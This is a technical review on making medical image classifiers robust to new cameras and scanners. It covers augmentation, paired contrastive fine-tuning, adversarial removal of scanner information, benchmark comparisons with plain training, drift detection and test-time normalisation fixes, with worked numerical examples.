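Training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies isn't enough to make a model robust to that corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a model can easily learn to ignore fine detail, but that ignoring low frequencies would discard much of the content of natural images.

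The last column of the table is more encouraging, since training on many corruptions helped with nearly every corruption that was left out. But the training set usually contained something similar. When Yin and colleagues left out shot noise, for example, the networks still trained on speckle noise. The gain on fog was only 0.6 points.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much this similarity matters. They recorded how each alteration changes a network's embeddings on average, then used these changes to calculate the distance between a corruption and the most similar alteration an augmentation method produces. Across 512 combinations of simple operations, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

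An augmentation can resemble a corruption even if it has a different name. Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur, contrast and brightness out of AugMix so that training would not overlap with ImageNet-C. But Mintun and colleagues point out that averaging several shifted copies of a picture produces something very like motion blur. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, augmentation with shifts and other geometric changes improved accuracy on motion-blurred images, while colour changes did not.

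They therefore built a second benchmark from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, with severities set so that it was about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a random square of each picture, had almost the same error, 49.2% and 49.3%. These were 8.9 and 8.8 points lower than the ordinary model's error. On the new corruptions, AugMix still reduced the error by 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian reduced it by only 1.1.

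The gain doesn't always shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. In *Suppress and Diversify*, which used the same two benchmarks, AugMix lowered the mCE by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 4.6 on the dissimilar corruptions. The modern recipe lowered it by 10.2 and 13.3. Broad augmentation therefore seems safer than augmentation with a single kind of damage, although the modern recipe also changed other parts of training.

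Even when a network is pretrained, training it on one kind of corruption can fail to help with another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) took a network pretrained on millions of images and fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 blurred or noisy pictures. The copies trained on blur improved on new blurred pictures but hardly changed on noisy ones, and the copies trained on noise hardly changed on blurred ones. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same.

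### More instruments and broader pretraining

Photographs from real cameras contain differences that developers would not think to simulate. To find out how much they help, the total number of training images has to stay the same, because otherwise the benefit could come simply from having more data. Baek and colleagues did this in another part of their fine-tuning experiment with ResNet-50. They replaced half of the training images with photographs from ImageNet-ES that were not part of its test set:

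| Fine-tuning images | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Originals with heavy digital augmentation | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced by real photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half replaced, with heavy digital augmentation | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on the real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points. Adding digital augmentation made the model more accurate on ImageNet-C but less accurate on the other two tests.

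The training and test photographs were taken with the same camera and screen in the same room, but they showed different pictures and used somewhat different settings. The experiment therefore shows that training on varied settings helps with new settings on the same camera, but not how much adding a second or third camera would help with a fourth.

The clinic could test this with its own data. Developers would train one model on 12,000 photographs from a single camera, another on 6,000 from each of two cameras, and another on 4,000 from each of three, then test all three models on a fourth camera. They should repeat this with different choices of cameras and several random seeds, because a training camera may resemble the test camera. They should also keep the share of diseased eyes the same for every camera, so that the model can't learn to predict disease from the camera used.

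Training may not require many images from a new source. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of two corruptions, impulse noise and motion blur, and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. The error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero. This fits the Camelyon17 result, where adding a single slide from the new hospital recovered much of the lost accuracy. If the clinic can borrow a new camera for a day, even a few hundred photographs might be worth adding to the training data.

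Broader pretraining is another source of variety. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset can give much better robustness than training from scratch. But the number of images is a poor guide to the benefit, as three models of nearly equal size in Baek and colleagues' tests illustrate:

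| Model | Pretraining images | Original pictures | Auto-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | About 1.2 million | 92.0% | 60.1% |
| OpenCLIP-b | 2 billion | 94.3% | 66.3% |
| DINOv2-b | 142 million | 93.6% | 74.5% |

DINOv2-b and OpenCLIP-b, the two models with broader pretraining, both did better than SwinV2-B on the real photographs. DINOv2-b beat OpenCLIP-b by 8 points, though it was trained on about a fourteenth as many images. DINOv2's training relies on heavy augmentation and curated data, and OpenCLIP's on captions, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. It does suggest that developers should choose a pretrained model by testing it on changes of instrument rather than by the size of its training set.

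### When augmentation removes the signal

Augmentation assumes that the original label is still correct for the altered image. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when software swaps the colours in the photograph. Training on such images teaches the model wrong labels. The Jensen-Shannon term doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the model for making the same prediction for the original and altered photographs.

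Medical images have similar problems. In diabetic retinopathy, small bleeds are red and deposits of fat are yellow, so a large change in hue can make one look like the other. Shifting the hue of the whole photograph slightly is safer, because a bleed still looks redder than the retina around it.

Training on even slightly altered data can sometimes teach a model to ignore what it is meant to measure. Suppose a model reads a sample's acidity from the colour of a paper test strip. A warmer lamp and a more acidic sample might change the strip's colour in the same way, so training the model to ignore the lamp would also teach it to ignore the acidity. A printed colour card beside the strip solves this, because the lamp changes the colour of both, while the sample changes only the strip.

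Developers can check how much a property matters by removing it from both training and test images. Tellez and colleagues obtained an average AUC of 0.939 with greyscale images, compared with 0.949 for the best method with colour. They conclude that colour was useful to the networks, but most of the information for these tasks was evidently in shapes and textures. If removing colour lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.75, strong colour augmentation would be a bad idea.

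### Choosing augmentations without the final test

Mintun and colleagues suggest dividing corruptions, as with ordinary data, into separate sets for training, validation and final testing, and making those sets dissimilar.

Changes that are certain to occur are an exception. If the clinic's archive will switch to JPEG quality 75, developers should train on images at that quality, and a test on new patients' images at that quality is then a fair test of that change. The test does not measure robustness to unexpected changes.

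For the retinal model with its four familiar cameras, the procedure could be:

1. **Set the final test aside.** It contains the photographs from the new camera and some simulated changes unlike any planned augmentation, such as sharpening and dark corners. If the developers train with random colour changes, white balance no longer belongs among the unexpected changes.
2. **Write down a few candidates.** These might be no augmentation, light colour changes, strong colour changes, and a broad mixture that includes noise and blur. The strengths should come from measurements of real cameras, and graders should confirm that the signs of disease survive.
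3. **Leave out each camera in turn.** Train every candidate on the other three cameras with several random seeds, the same photographs and the same number of training steps. Test it on the omitted camera and on a separate set of corruptions for development.
4. **Apply a rule chosen in advance.** For example, pick the candidate with the highest accuracy on its worst omitted camera, provided that held-out accuracy falls by no more than half a point.
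5. **Retrain on all four cameras and run the final test once.**

In the earlier example, accuracy on the omitted cameras averaged 86% and was 70% on the worst one. Suppose mild colour changes raise these figures to 89% and 82%, and strong ones raise them to 90% and 79%. Under the rule in step 4, the developers would choose the mild changes, despite their slightly lower average, if held-out accuracy stays within its limit.

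If the chosen model fails the final test and the developers then change the augmentation, that test has become part of development. They need photographs from new patients to check the new model on the same camera, and photographs from another camera to find out whether it works with unfamiliar cameras.

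## Training a model to ignore the instrument

Augmentation treats all training images alike, whichever instrument recorded them. But developers usually know which instrument recorded each image, and can use that information in the training loss. The most direct way is to use paired captures, which are recordings of the same specimen on two instruments, because the differences within a pair are the ones the model should ignore.

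### How paired training works

A contrastive loss penalises the distance between the embeddings of two paired images and also pushes apart the embeddings of different specimens. If it only penalised the distance between paired images, a network could reduce that distance to zero by giving every image the same embedding, which would be useless.

ScanGen, the method in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, does this with two terms. If d is the distance between two embeddings (1 minus their cosine similarity), then

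loss = (1 − α) × d(same specimen, two scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(two specimens, same scanner))².

The first term pulls paired images together, and the second pushes different specimens apart until they are r apart. Suppose two scans of one specimen are 0.4 apart, while two specimens on one scanner are 0.2 apart, because the embedding mostly reflects the scanner. With α = 0.2 and r = 1, the loss is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.8², or about 0.26. If the two distances were swapped, the loss would be about 0.10.

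SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, sets the network a matching task instead. It uses PLISM, a public dataset in which researchers stained slices of 46 human tissues with 13 recipes and scanned them on seven scanners. Aligned images show the same 16,278 locations under all 91 combinations of stain and scanner. Each training step works as follows:

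1. Pick two combinations, a and b, and 900 locations.
2. Compare the tile (a small square of the image) at location i under a with all 900 tiles under b.
3. Adjust the network so that the tile from the same location becomes the most similar one.
4. Do the same with a and b swapped.

The loss for tile i is

loss = −ln [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)].

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between tile i under a and tile j under b, and the sum runs over the 900 tiles under b. The constant τ is 0.07, which gives small differences in similarity a large effect. The weights wᵢⱼ are 1 except for tiles that probably show the same tissue type as tile i. Changing those weights hardly improved the results. With all weights at 1, the fraction is the probability the network gives the correct match. Suppose there are only three candidates, with similarities of 0.8 for the correct one and 0.75 and 0.5 for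 the others. The probability is 67% and the loss is 0.41. If training lowers the 0.75 to 0.6, the probability rises to 93% and the loss falls to 0.07.

All the candidates come from b so that the network can't find the match by recognising the scanner. If the correct tile came from b and the wrong ones from a, training would reward the network for encoding the scanner, which it should ignore. When every candidate comes from b, an embedding that captured only stain and scanner would be equally similar to all 900 tiles, so the network would do no better than guessing. To do better, it has to encode the tissue in a form that stays similar across scanners.

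### What paired training improves

ScanGen used a dataset of 323 lung-cancer specimens, scanned on six scanners, to predict whether a tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR. It left the pretrained encoders unchanged, trained a small network on top using pairs from 54 specimens, and tested it on 224 others. It measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the model's raw scores across scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean.

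| Encoder | AUC, ordinary | AUC, ScanGen | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Both measures improved for all five encoders. With 224 specimens, AUC gains of 0.011 to 0.034 could partly be luck. The measure of disagreement is also imperfect, because it depends on where the scores are centred. Raw scores of 1.0 and 1.4 give a disagreement of 0.17, but adding 1 to both lowers it to 0.09, although the scores are as far apart as before.

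Training with three of the six scanners reduced disagreement across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five scanners. The worst combinations most often included both Leica Aperio models. A clinic that borrows cameras to make paired photographs should therefore choose cameras of different makes.

SPECTRA changes the encoder itself, using an adapter with less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder, so the adapted encoder can be used for many tasks. The table shows the robustness index, averaged over three datasets, and the average AUC on 38 tasks from CPTAC, a collection of tumour slides not used to train SPECTRA.

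| Encoder | Index before | Index after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

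The index gains are somewhat overstated because SPECTRA used the same index to decide when to stop training and which version of each model to keep, as the paper acknowledges. This selection can't account for most of the improvement, since in a separate trial Phikon-v2 still had an index of 0.82 after 750 steps, long after training normally stopped. The gains on the CPTAC tasks are smaller but are better evidence, because those tasks weren't used in the selection.

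SPECTRA also helped with stains and scanners that the developers had kept out of training. Given a tile, the encoders had to find the same location among 256 tiles from another scanner. Fine-tuning raised their success rate from 75–98% to at least 99%. For matching across stains, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The locations had appeared in training, so these results cover new stains and scanners but not new tissue.

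Filiot and colleagues raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 by fine-tuning, but they have not published their training objective, so other researchers can't reproduce the work. They conclude that correcting only the final embeddings would remove only part of the scanner's effect, although in H-Optimus-0 the scanner seemed to shift all embeddings by roughly the same amount, which a simple correction might undo. Their evidence is that fine-tuning made tiles easy to match across scanners about eight layers earlier than before, and also gave a better final result than the original encoder.

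Fine-tuning did not make every encoder robust. On the Camelyon slides, the original Phikon's index rose only from 0.011 to 0.244, so the hospital still affected the encoder's output much more than the tumour did.

### What it can cost

SPECTRA increased the average calibration error of four of the seven encoders, three of them by more than the variation between seeds. Much of the increase came from BRACS, a breast-cancer dataset with 570 test images. Without it, calibration worsened for only two encoders. In Filiot and colleagues' results, calibration error rose for five of the ten encoders, for example from 3.0 to 3.7 points for H0-mini. They report "no observed trade-off", but they base this on overall rankings.

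SPECTRA's clearest loss was on TCGA-uniform, where a classifier sorts tumour images into 32 classes. The developers tested seven encoders with three kinds of classifier, and the score fell in 20 of the 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points.

This loss may be harmless. Hospital and cancer type are linked in TCGA, so an encoder that can no longer use the hospital as a shortcut should score lower. But fine-tuning may also have removed useful biological information. PLISM's stains are on neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so training to match them could teach an encoder to ignore fine details that matter. The developers say their experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

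One result from CPTAC suggests that some biology was lost. The AUC for grading squamous-cell lung cancers fell for all seven encoders, by 0.016 to 0.085. All these tumours are of one type, so a link between hospital and cancer type can't explain the drop. But grading these cancers is only one of 38 tasks, and all seven encoders were tested on the same slides. A better test would use the same 32 classes of tumour from hospitals outside TCGA. If the fine-tuned encoders did better there, fine-tuning probably removed only shortcuts.

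Aligned embeddings don't guarantee better predictions either. In *Mind the Gap*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) scanned 44 skin tumours from dogs on five scanners and pretrained a network on matching images from three of them. The embeddings became more similar across all five scanners, including the two left out of pretraining. But when they trained the network to outline tumours, its outlines overlapped only slightly more with the experts'. All versions of the model did worst on the same scanner, mainly because they marked too little tumour, even though they had all trained on its images. Some scanners may show tumours more clearly than others, which alignment can't fix.

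Later training can also undo robustness. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) started with an encoder that was already stable across types of scan. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse on every dataset than a method that left the encoder unchanged. Developers should therefore repeat their tests on new instruments after any fine-tuning.

### Training with instrument labels alone

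Most datasets contain no paired captures, but they often record which instrument took each image. Adversarial training uses these labels to remove traces of the instrument from the embeddings. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, applied it to brain scans from three MRI scanners, with the task of predicting a person's age. They repeat three steps:

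1. Train the feature extractor and the age predictor to predict age.
2. Keep the extractor fixed and train a second classifier to identify the scanner from the embedding.
3. Keep that classifier fixed and adjust the extractor so that the classifier gives every scanner the same probability.

With N scanners and predicted probabilities pₙ, the third step minimises the confusion loss, −(1/N) Σ ln pₙ. If the classifier gives three scanners probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is 1.61. The minimum, 1.10, occurs when each probability is one third. An older method, DANN, instead trains the extractor to maximise the classifier's errors. This goal is less suitable because the output of a classifier that is reliably wrong still contains information about the scanner.

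Dinsdale and colleagues report that they removed the scanner information with a negligible loss of performance. But if a classifier can't identify the scanner, another one still might, so developers should check by training a new classifier on the finished embeddings. It also matters where they attach the scanner classifier during training. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026) calls an earlier attempt to remove scanner information at a single layer "rather ineffective" and attaches scanner classifiers at several depths instead.

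Other methods align the embeddings across instruments without a second classifier. CORAL matches their averages and covariances, and MMD minimizes a more general measure of the difference between their distributions.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use features for which the same final classifier is best on every instrument. Suppose shape indicates the correct label in 90% of photographs from either of two cameras, while texture does so in 98% from one camera and 86% from the other. Texture is right more often on average (92%), so ordinary training relies on it more. But the best weight for texture differs between the cameras, so IRM penalises its use and favours shape. If texture is right only 60% of the time on a third camera and shape is still right 90% of the time, shape will be the better choice. Alignment could miss this problem, because if half of the eyes from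 each camera are diseased, each texture value is equally common on both cameras.

### Whether these methods beat plain training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested such methods under equal conditions. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven datasets, each divided into domains such as different camera traps or styles of picture. They trained 45,900 networks, holding one domain out each time for the final test. Plain training minimised the average error over all the training domains, mostly with a ResNet-50 and ordinary augmentation.

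Each method has settings, such as the strength of its penalty, and someone has to choose them without seeing the test domain. The researchers compared three ways of doing this. They used held-out images from the training domains, left out each training domain in turn, or used images from the test domain itself. The last is unrealistic, but it shows what a method could achieve if the settings were right. These are average accuracies over the seven datasets:

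| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving domains out | Chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

None of the eight alternatives they tried beat plain training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings.

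Colored MNIST shows why the choice of settings matters. Its images are handwritten digits in colours whose link to the label changes between domains. When the researchers chose settings on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When they chose on the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. IRM could therefore produce a better model, but choosing settings on the usual validation images didn't find it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests this happens because the validation images contain the same misleading pattern as the training images. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points worse than plain training even with settings chosen on the test domain.

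Leaving domains out did worse than using held-out images from all training domains, but most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, plain training averages 68.7% when domains are left out and 69.5% with held-out images from all of them. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence against choosing augmentations by leaving out one camera at a time, which still has the advantage of testing on an unfamiliar camera.

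None of the seven datasets isolates a change of instrument, and some involve much larger changes, such as from photographs to cartoons. Camelyon17 comes closer, and the older methods did badly on it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports accuracies at the unseen hospital of 73.3% for plain training, 60.9% for IRM, 59.2% for CORAL and 94.8% for its own method. That method first learns how images differ between the training hospitals, then trains the classifier to give the same answer when software alters an image in those ways. Its lead over plain training is more than three times the standard deviation that Koh and colleagues found between seeds at this hospital.

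Newer methods do somewhat better than plain training on DomainBed's own datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for plain training, 81.1% for IRM and 83.5% for CORAL, compared with 85.5% for Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM, which are newer. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reached 85.7% with plain training in 2020, so part of the apparent progress may come from a weaker baseline. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) still finds that many methods don't consistently beat plain training in fair comparisons, while combining several models often helps substantially. In pathology, a benchmark in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) found that adding simple stain augmentation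 to plain training improved results considerably.

A recent result, also in pathology, is more favourable to alignment. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, fine-tuned two encoders on lung-cancer images from four hospitals and aligned the embeddings separately for each type of cancer. Balanced accuracy at unseen hospitals rose from 81.6% to 83.8% for one encoder and from 80.5% to 82.5% for the other. But the baseline was a simple classifier on the unmodified encoder, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning rather than alignment.

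Developers should therefore start with plain training and good augmentation, and keep a more elaborate method only if it does better on cameras left out of training.

### When the instrument and the label are related

Removing every trace of the instrument can make predictions worse. Suppose one camera is in a screening clinic where 10% of eyes are diseased, and another is in a hospital where 50% are. If adversarial training succeeds completely, the embeddings have the same distribution for both cameras, so the model must call the same share of eyes diseased in both places. If it is always right at the hospital, it calls half of the eyes at the clinic diseased, and at least 40% of its answers there are wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves more generally that a model whose embeddings have the same distribution for two sources can't have a low error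 on both when the shares of the labels differ between them.

Vardi and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they used unlabelled images from a new hospital to adapt encoders to it. With equal numbers of each cancer type, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.8 points, depending on the encoder and the cancer. When 70% of the new hospital's images showed one type, the gains shrank to between 1.7 and 6.2 points.

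Aligning each class separately helps, because diseased eyes from the two cameras should look alike even if one camera photographed more of them. Dinsdale and colleagues suggest instead removing scanner information using only a subset of people who are similar across scanners. Paired captures avoid the problem altogether, because both instruments record the same specimens.

Reweighting cannot help if a label occurs on only one instrument. Moyer and Golland (2021) point out in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome* that correctly predicting a disease that appears in only one scanner's data would reveal which scanner was used. A completely scanner-invariant model must therefore miss some of those cases or wrongly predict the disease on other scanners.

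They also prove that complete invariance can be harmful even when instrument and label are unrelated. If I(Y; X | s) is the information that images from scanner s contain about the label, an invariant model's prediction Ŷ satisfies

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ the smallest I(Y; X | s) over all scanners.

The worst scanner thus limits what the model can use from all of them. If one of the retinal clinic's cameras is too blurry to show the smallest lesions, a completely invariant model can't use those lesions in sharp photographs either. Moyer and Golland therefore expect partial invariance to work better in most cases. Developers can try several penalty strengths and check accuracy on each camera, including the sharpest.

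The opposite approach is to tell the model about the instrument. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave classifiers a short description of each picture's style, such as "a pencil sketch". On PACS, this usually beat plain training on the pooled data, though the largest pretrained models gained little or nothing. A retinal model could similarly receive the camera's resolution and flash settings, and use the smallest lesions only when the camera can show them. But if one camera recorded most of the diseased eyes, the model could learn to predict disease from the camera.

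## Correcting for a new instrument after training

A clinic that buys a new camera often can't retrain its model, because it has neither the original training images nor labelled images from the new camera. Once someone notices that the instrument has changed, the clinic can still correct the images before they reach the model, or adjust some numbers inside the model or its outputs.

### Noticing the change

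The easiest check uses the metadata in image files. This usually includes the camera's make, software version and exposure settings, so software can warn staff when any of them changes. The check won't reveal an ageing lamp or a dirty lens.

Photographing a reference object can reveal a change in the camera or in how staff use it. Suppose staff photograph the same model eye every Monday, and its average brightness has been 120, with a standard deviation of 2 between weeks. If it is 111 this Monday, 4.5 standard deviations below average, then the camera or the way staff used it has changed, because the model eye hasn't. In Choi's example of the pollution sensor, a reference object would also show whether the pollution or the sensor had changed, which the readings alone couldn't.

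Developers can also test whether recent images differ statistically from older ones. Roschewitz and colleagues' results with mammography scanners suggest comparing embeddings rather than outputs. A simple permutation test works like this:

1. Average the embeddings of 250 old images and of 250 recent ones, and measure the distance between the two averages.
2. Shuffle the 500 images into two random groups of 250 and measure the distance again.
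3. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times. If fewer than 10 of the random distances are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test doesn't identify the cause, since a change in patients also changes the embeddings, and it doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. In their blood-cell study, Sharma and Tapadiva drew equal numbers of each cell type from four datasets and trained a linear classifier to identify the dataset from the embeddings. The classifier was at least 99% accurate for all 11 encoders they tried, but its accuracy was almost unrelated to how much performance each encoder lost on new datasets (the rank correlation was −0.09). Its accuracy varied so little between encoders that a strong correlation was unlikely. Still, a test that detects a difference for every encoder can't show which ones do badly on new datasets, and Aubreville's measure of the distance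 between scanners had the same weakness.

Whether a test detects a difference between cameras also depends on the sample size. With 10,000 images from each camera, it will detect a difference in average brightness of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is harmless to most models. With 50 images from each, it will miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three, even though a difference that large could change some decisions. A detected difference is therefore a reason to test the model on labelled or paired images, and finding no difference is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

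### Standardising the data

Chemists have long had a good method, calibration transfer, to correct for a new instrument. A spectrometer measures how much light a sample absorbs at many wavelengths, and a model uses these readings to estimate, say, the protein content of wheat. When a laboratory buys a new spectrometer, it can keep the model by measuring the same reference samples on both instruments and learning to convert the new instrument's readings into those the old one would have given.

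Suppose that at one wavelength two reference samples read 0.20 and 0.60 on the old instrument, and 0.30 and 0.80 on the new one. The line through these points is

old reading = 0.8 × new reading − 0.04,

so a later sample that reads 0.50 on the new instrument would have read 0.36 on the old one. If the new instrument's wavelengths are slightly out of step with the old one's, a conversion at a single wavelength isn't enough. Piecewise direct standardisation therefore predicts each old reading from a small window of neighbouring new ones. A conversion that used all the wavelengths at once could have hundreds of coefficients, which would fit ten reference samples perfectly and later samples badly.

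Because both instruments measure the same samples, a difference between two harvests can't be mistaken for a difference between instruments. But the samples must not dry out or decay between measurements, and they have to cover the range of later samples. The clinic could similarly photograph a printed colour chart with both cameras, although a flat chart is of little use for measuring differences in focus or field of view inside an eye.

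Without shared samples, software can only make new images resemble old ones on average. Simple forms of stain normalisation give each slide the same average and spread of colours as a reference slide. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) compares a stain-normalised collection of bowel tissue, on which pathology models averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy, with an unnormalised one, on which they averaged 86.9%. Averaging each model's predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of an image gained only 0.3 points.

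Normalisation can also remove real differences. Cell nuclei take up the purple dye, so a slide crowded with tumour cells is more purple than one that is mostly fat, and matching their average colours makes the tumour slide too pale. Normalisation isn't a complete correction either, since Kömen and colleagues still found that performance dropped between hospitals after they normalised stains and corrected the embeddings.

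Other kinds of medical image show a similar partial benefit. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods of adapting to new images without labels, using the task of outlining organs or lesions in seven types of image. The most consistent methods changed the images rather than the model. The best of these replaces the gradual variations in brightness across a new image with ones typical of the training data.

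For photographs of the retina, the average Dice score was 0.955 on held-out images from the original sources and 0.895 on images from new ones. Methods that change the images raised the score on new sources to 0.908 on average. Across the seven types of image, these methods recovered between 19% and 46% of the loss. The new images also came from other hospitals and other patients, so the equipment may not have caused all of the loss. On pathology images, 13 of the 20 adaptation methods lowered the Dice score and only 6 raised it.

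### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many networks standardise their internal features with batch normalisation, which subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. After training, the network normally keeps using the mean and standard deviation from the training images. If a new camera changes the feature's values, a developer can replace both with estimates from unlabelled images from that camera.

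Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. For an eye with a value of 14, the network passes (14 − 10)/2 = 2 to the next layer. A new camera halves every value and adds 3, so the same eye now has a value of 10. If the network still uses the training mean and standard deviation, it passes on (10 − 10)/2 = 0. The new images have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and if the network uses those instead, it passes on (10 − 8)/1 = 2, as before.

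This works because the patients are the same. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the feature was 14 in every diseased eye and 9 in every healthy one, and 20% of eyes were diseased, which gives exactly the mean and standard deviation above. The next layer calls an eye diseased if the standardised value is above 0.75. The last row of the table is for a specialist clinic that uses the old camera but has 80% diseased eyes:

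| Images | Mean used | Standard deviation used | Diseased eye | Healthy eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 10 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| New camera, old statistics | 10 | 2 | 0 | −1.25 |
| New camera, re-estimated | 8 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Old camera in specialist clinic, re-estimated | 13 | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |

In the specialist clinic the model misses every diseased eye, although the camera hasn't changed and the old statistics would have given the right answer each time. The mean is higher because more patients are ill, but the correction adjusts for the rise as if the camera had changed.

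When the classes are as common as before, re-estimation can help a lot with very little work. Eastwood and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 55.8% to 84.0% on tissue from four new hospitals. With few new images, it is safer to blend the old and new statistics. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) does this by weighting the old statistics as if they came from N images. If N is 10 and there are 30 new images, the mean in the example would be (10 × 10 + 30 × 8)/40, or 8.5.

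The failure with changed class frequencies is well documented. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that re-estimating from batches that contained only one class severely reduced accuracy, even when the images were unaltered. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026), the harm tended to be greater when class frequencies differed more between the datasets (rank correlation 0.62).

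Keeping the old statistics in a network's later normalisation layers can avoid part of the damage. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) reports that accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell below 50% when all the images came from one class, but stayed high if the statistics in the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers were left unchanged. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class, while later ones respond to features of particular classes.

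In the blood-cell study, the problem appears at the cell frequencies a laboratory would normally see, with neutrophils outnumbering the other white blood cells. Sharma and Tapadiva re-standardised the embeddings of 15 encoders on three new datasets, each with six different mixes of cell types. Macro F1 rose by 0.032 on average, but it fell in 6 of the 18 combinations of dataset and mix. With a typical clinical mix, it fell by 0.07.

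They then calculated the mean embedding of each predicted cell type and gave these means equal weight. In the example with the eyes, this would give (14 + 9)/2 = 11.5 in both clinics, however many patients were ill. Average macro F1 now rose in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 overall, though individual encoders still sometimes did worse. The method sorts the cells by the model's own predictions, and with the true cell types the gain would have been 0.098. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend using the method with more than 32 cells at a time.

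They also tried a standard correction for changed class frequencies, and it lowered the score in all 18 combinations. The method corrects only for a change in the mix of cells, but the scanner had changed too.

### Making predictions more confident

Tent, a widely used method from 2021, re-estimates the normalisation statistics and then also trains the network on the new images without labels. Its loss is the entropy of the predictions,

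H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is low when the model is confident. A prediction of 60% disease and 40% no disease has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.33. Tent adjusts only the scale and offset that follow each normalisation step. The idea behind it, as *WISE-ATTA* (2026) explains, is that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing which class it predicts. If the prediction is wrong, however, Tent makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

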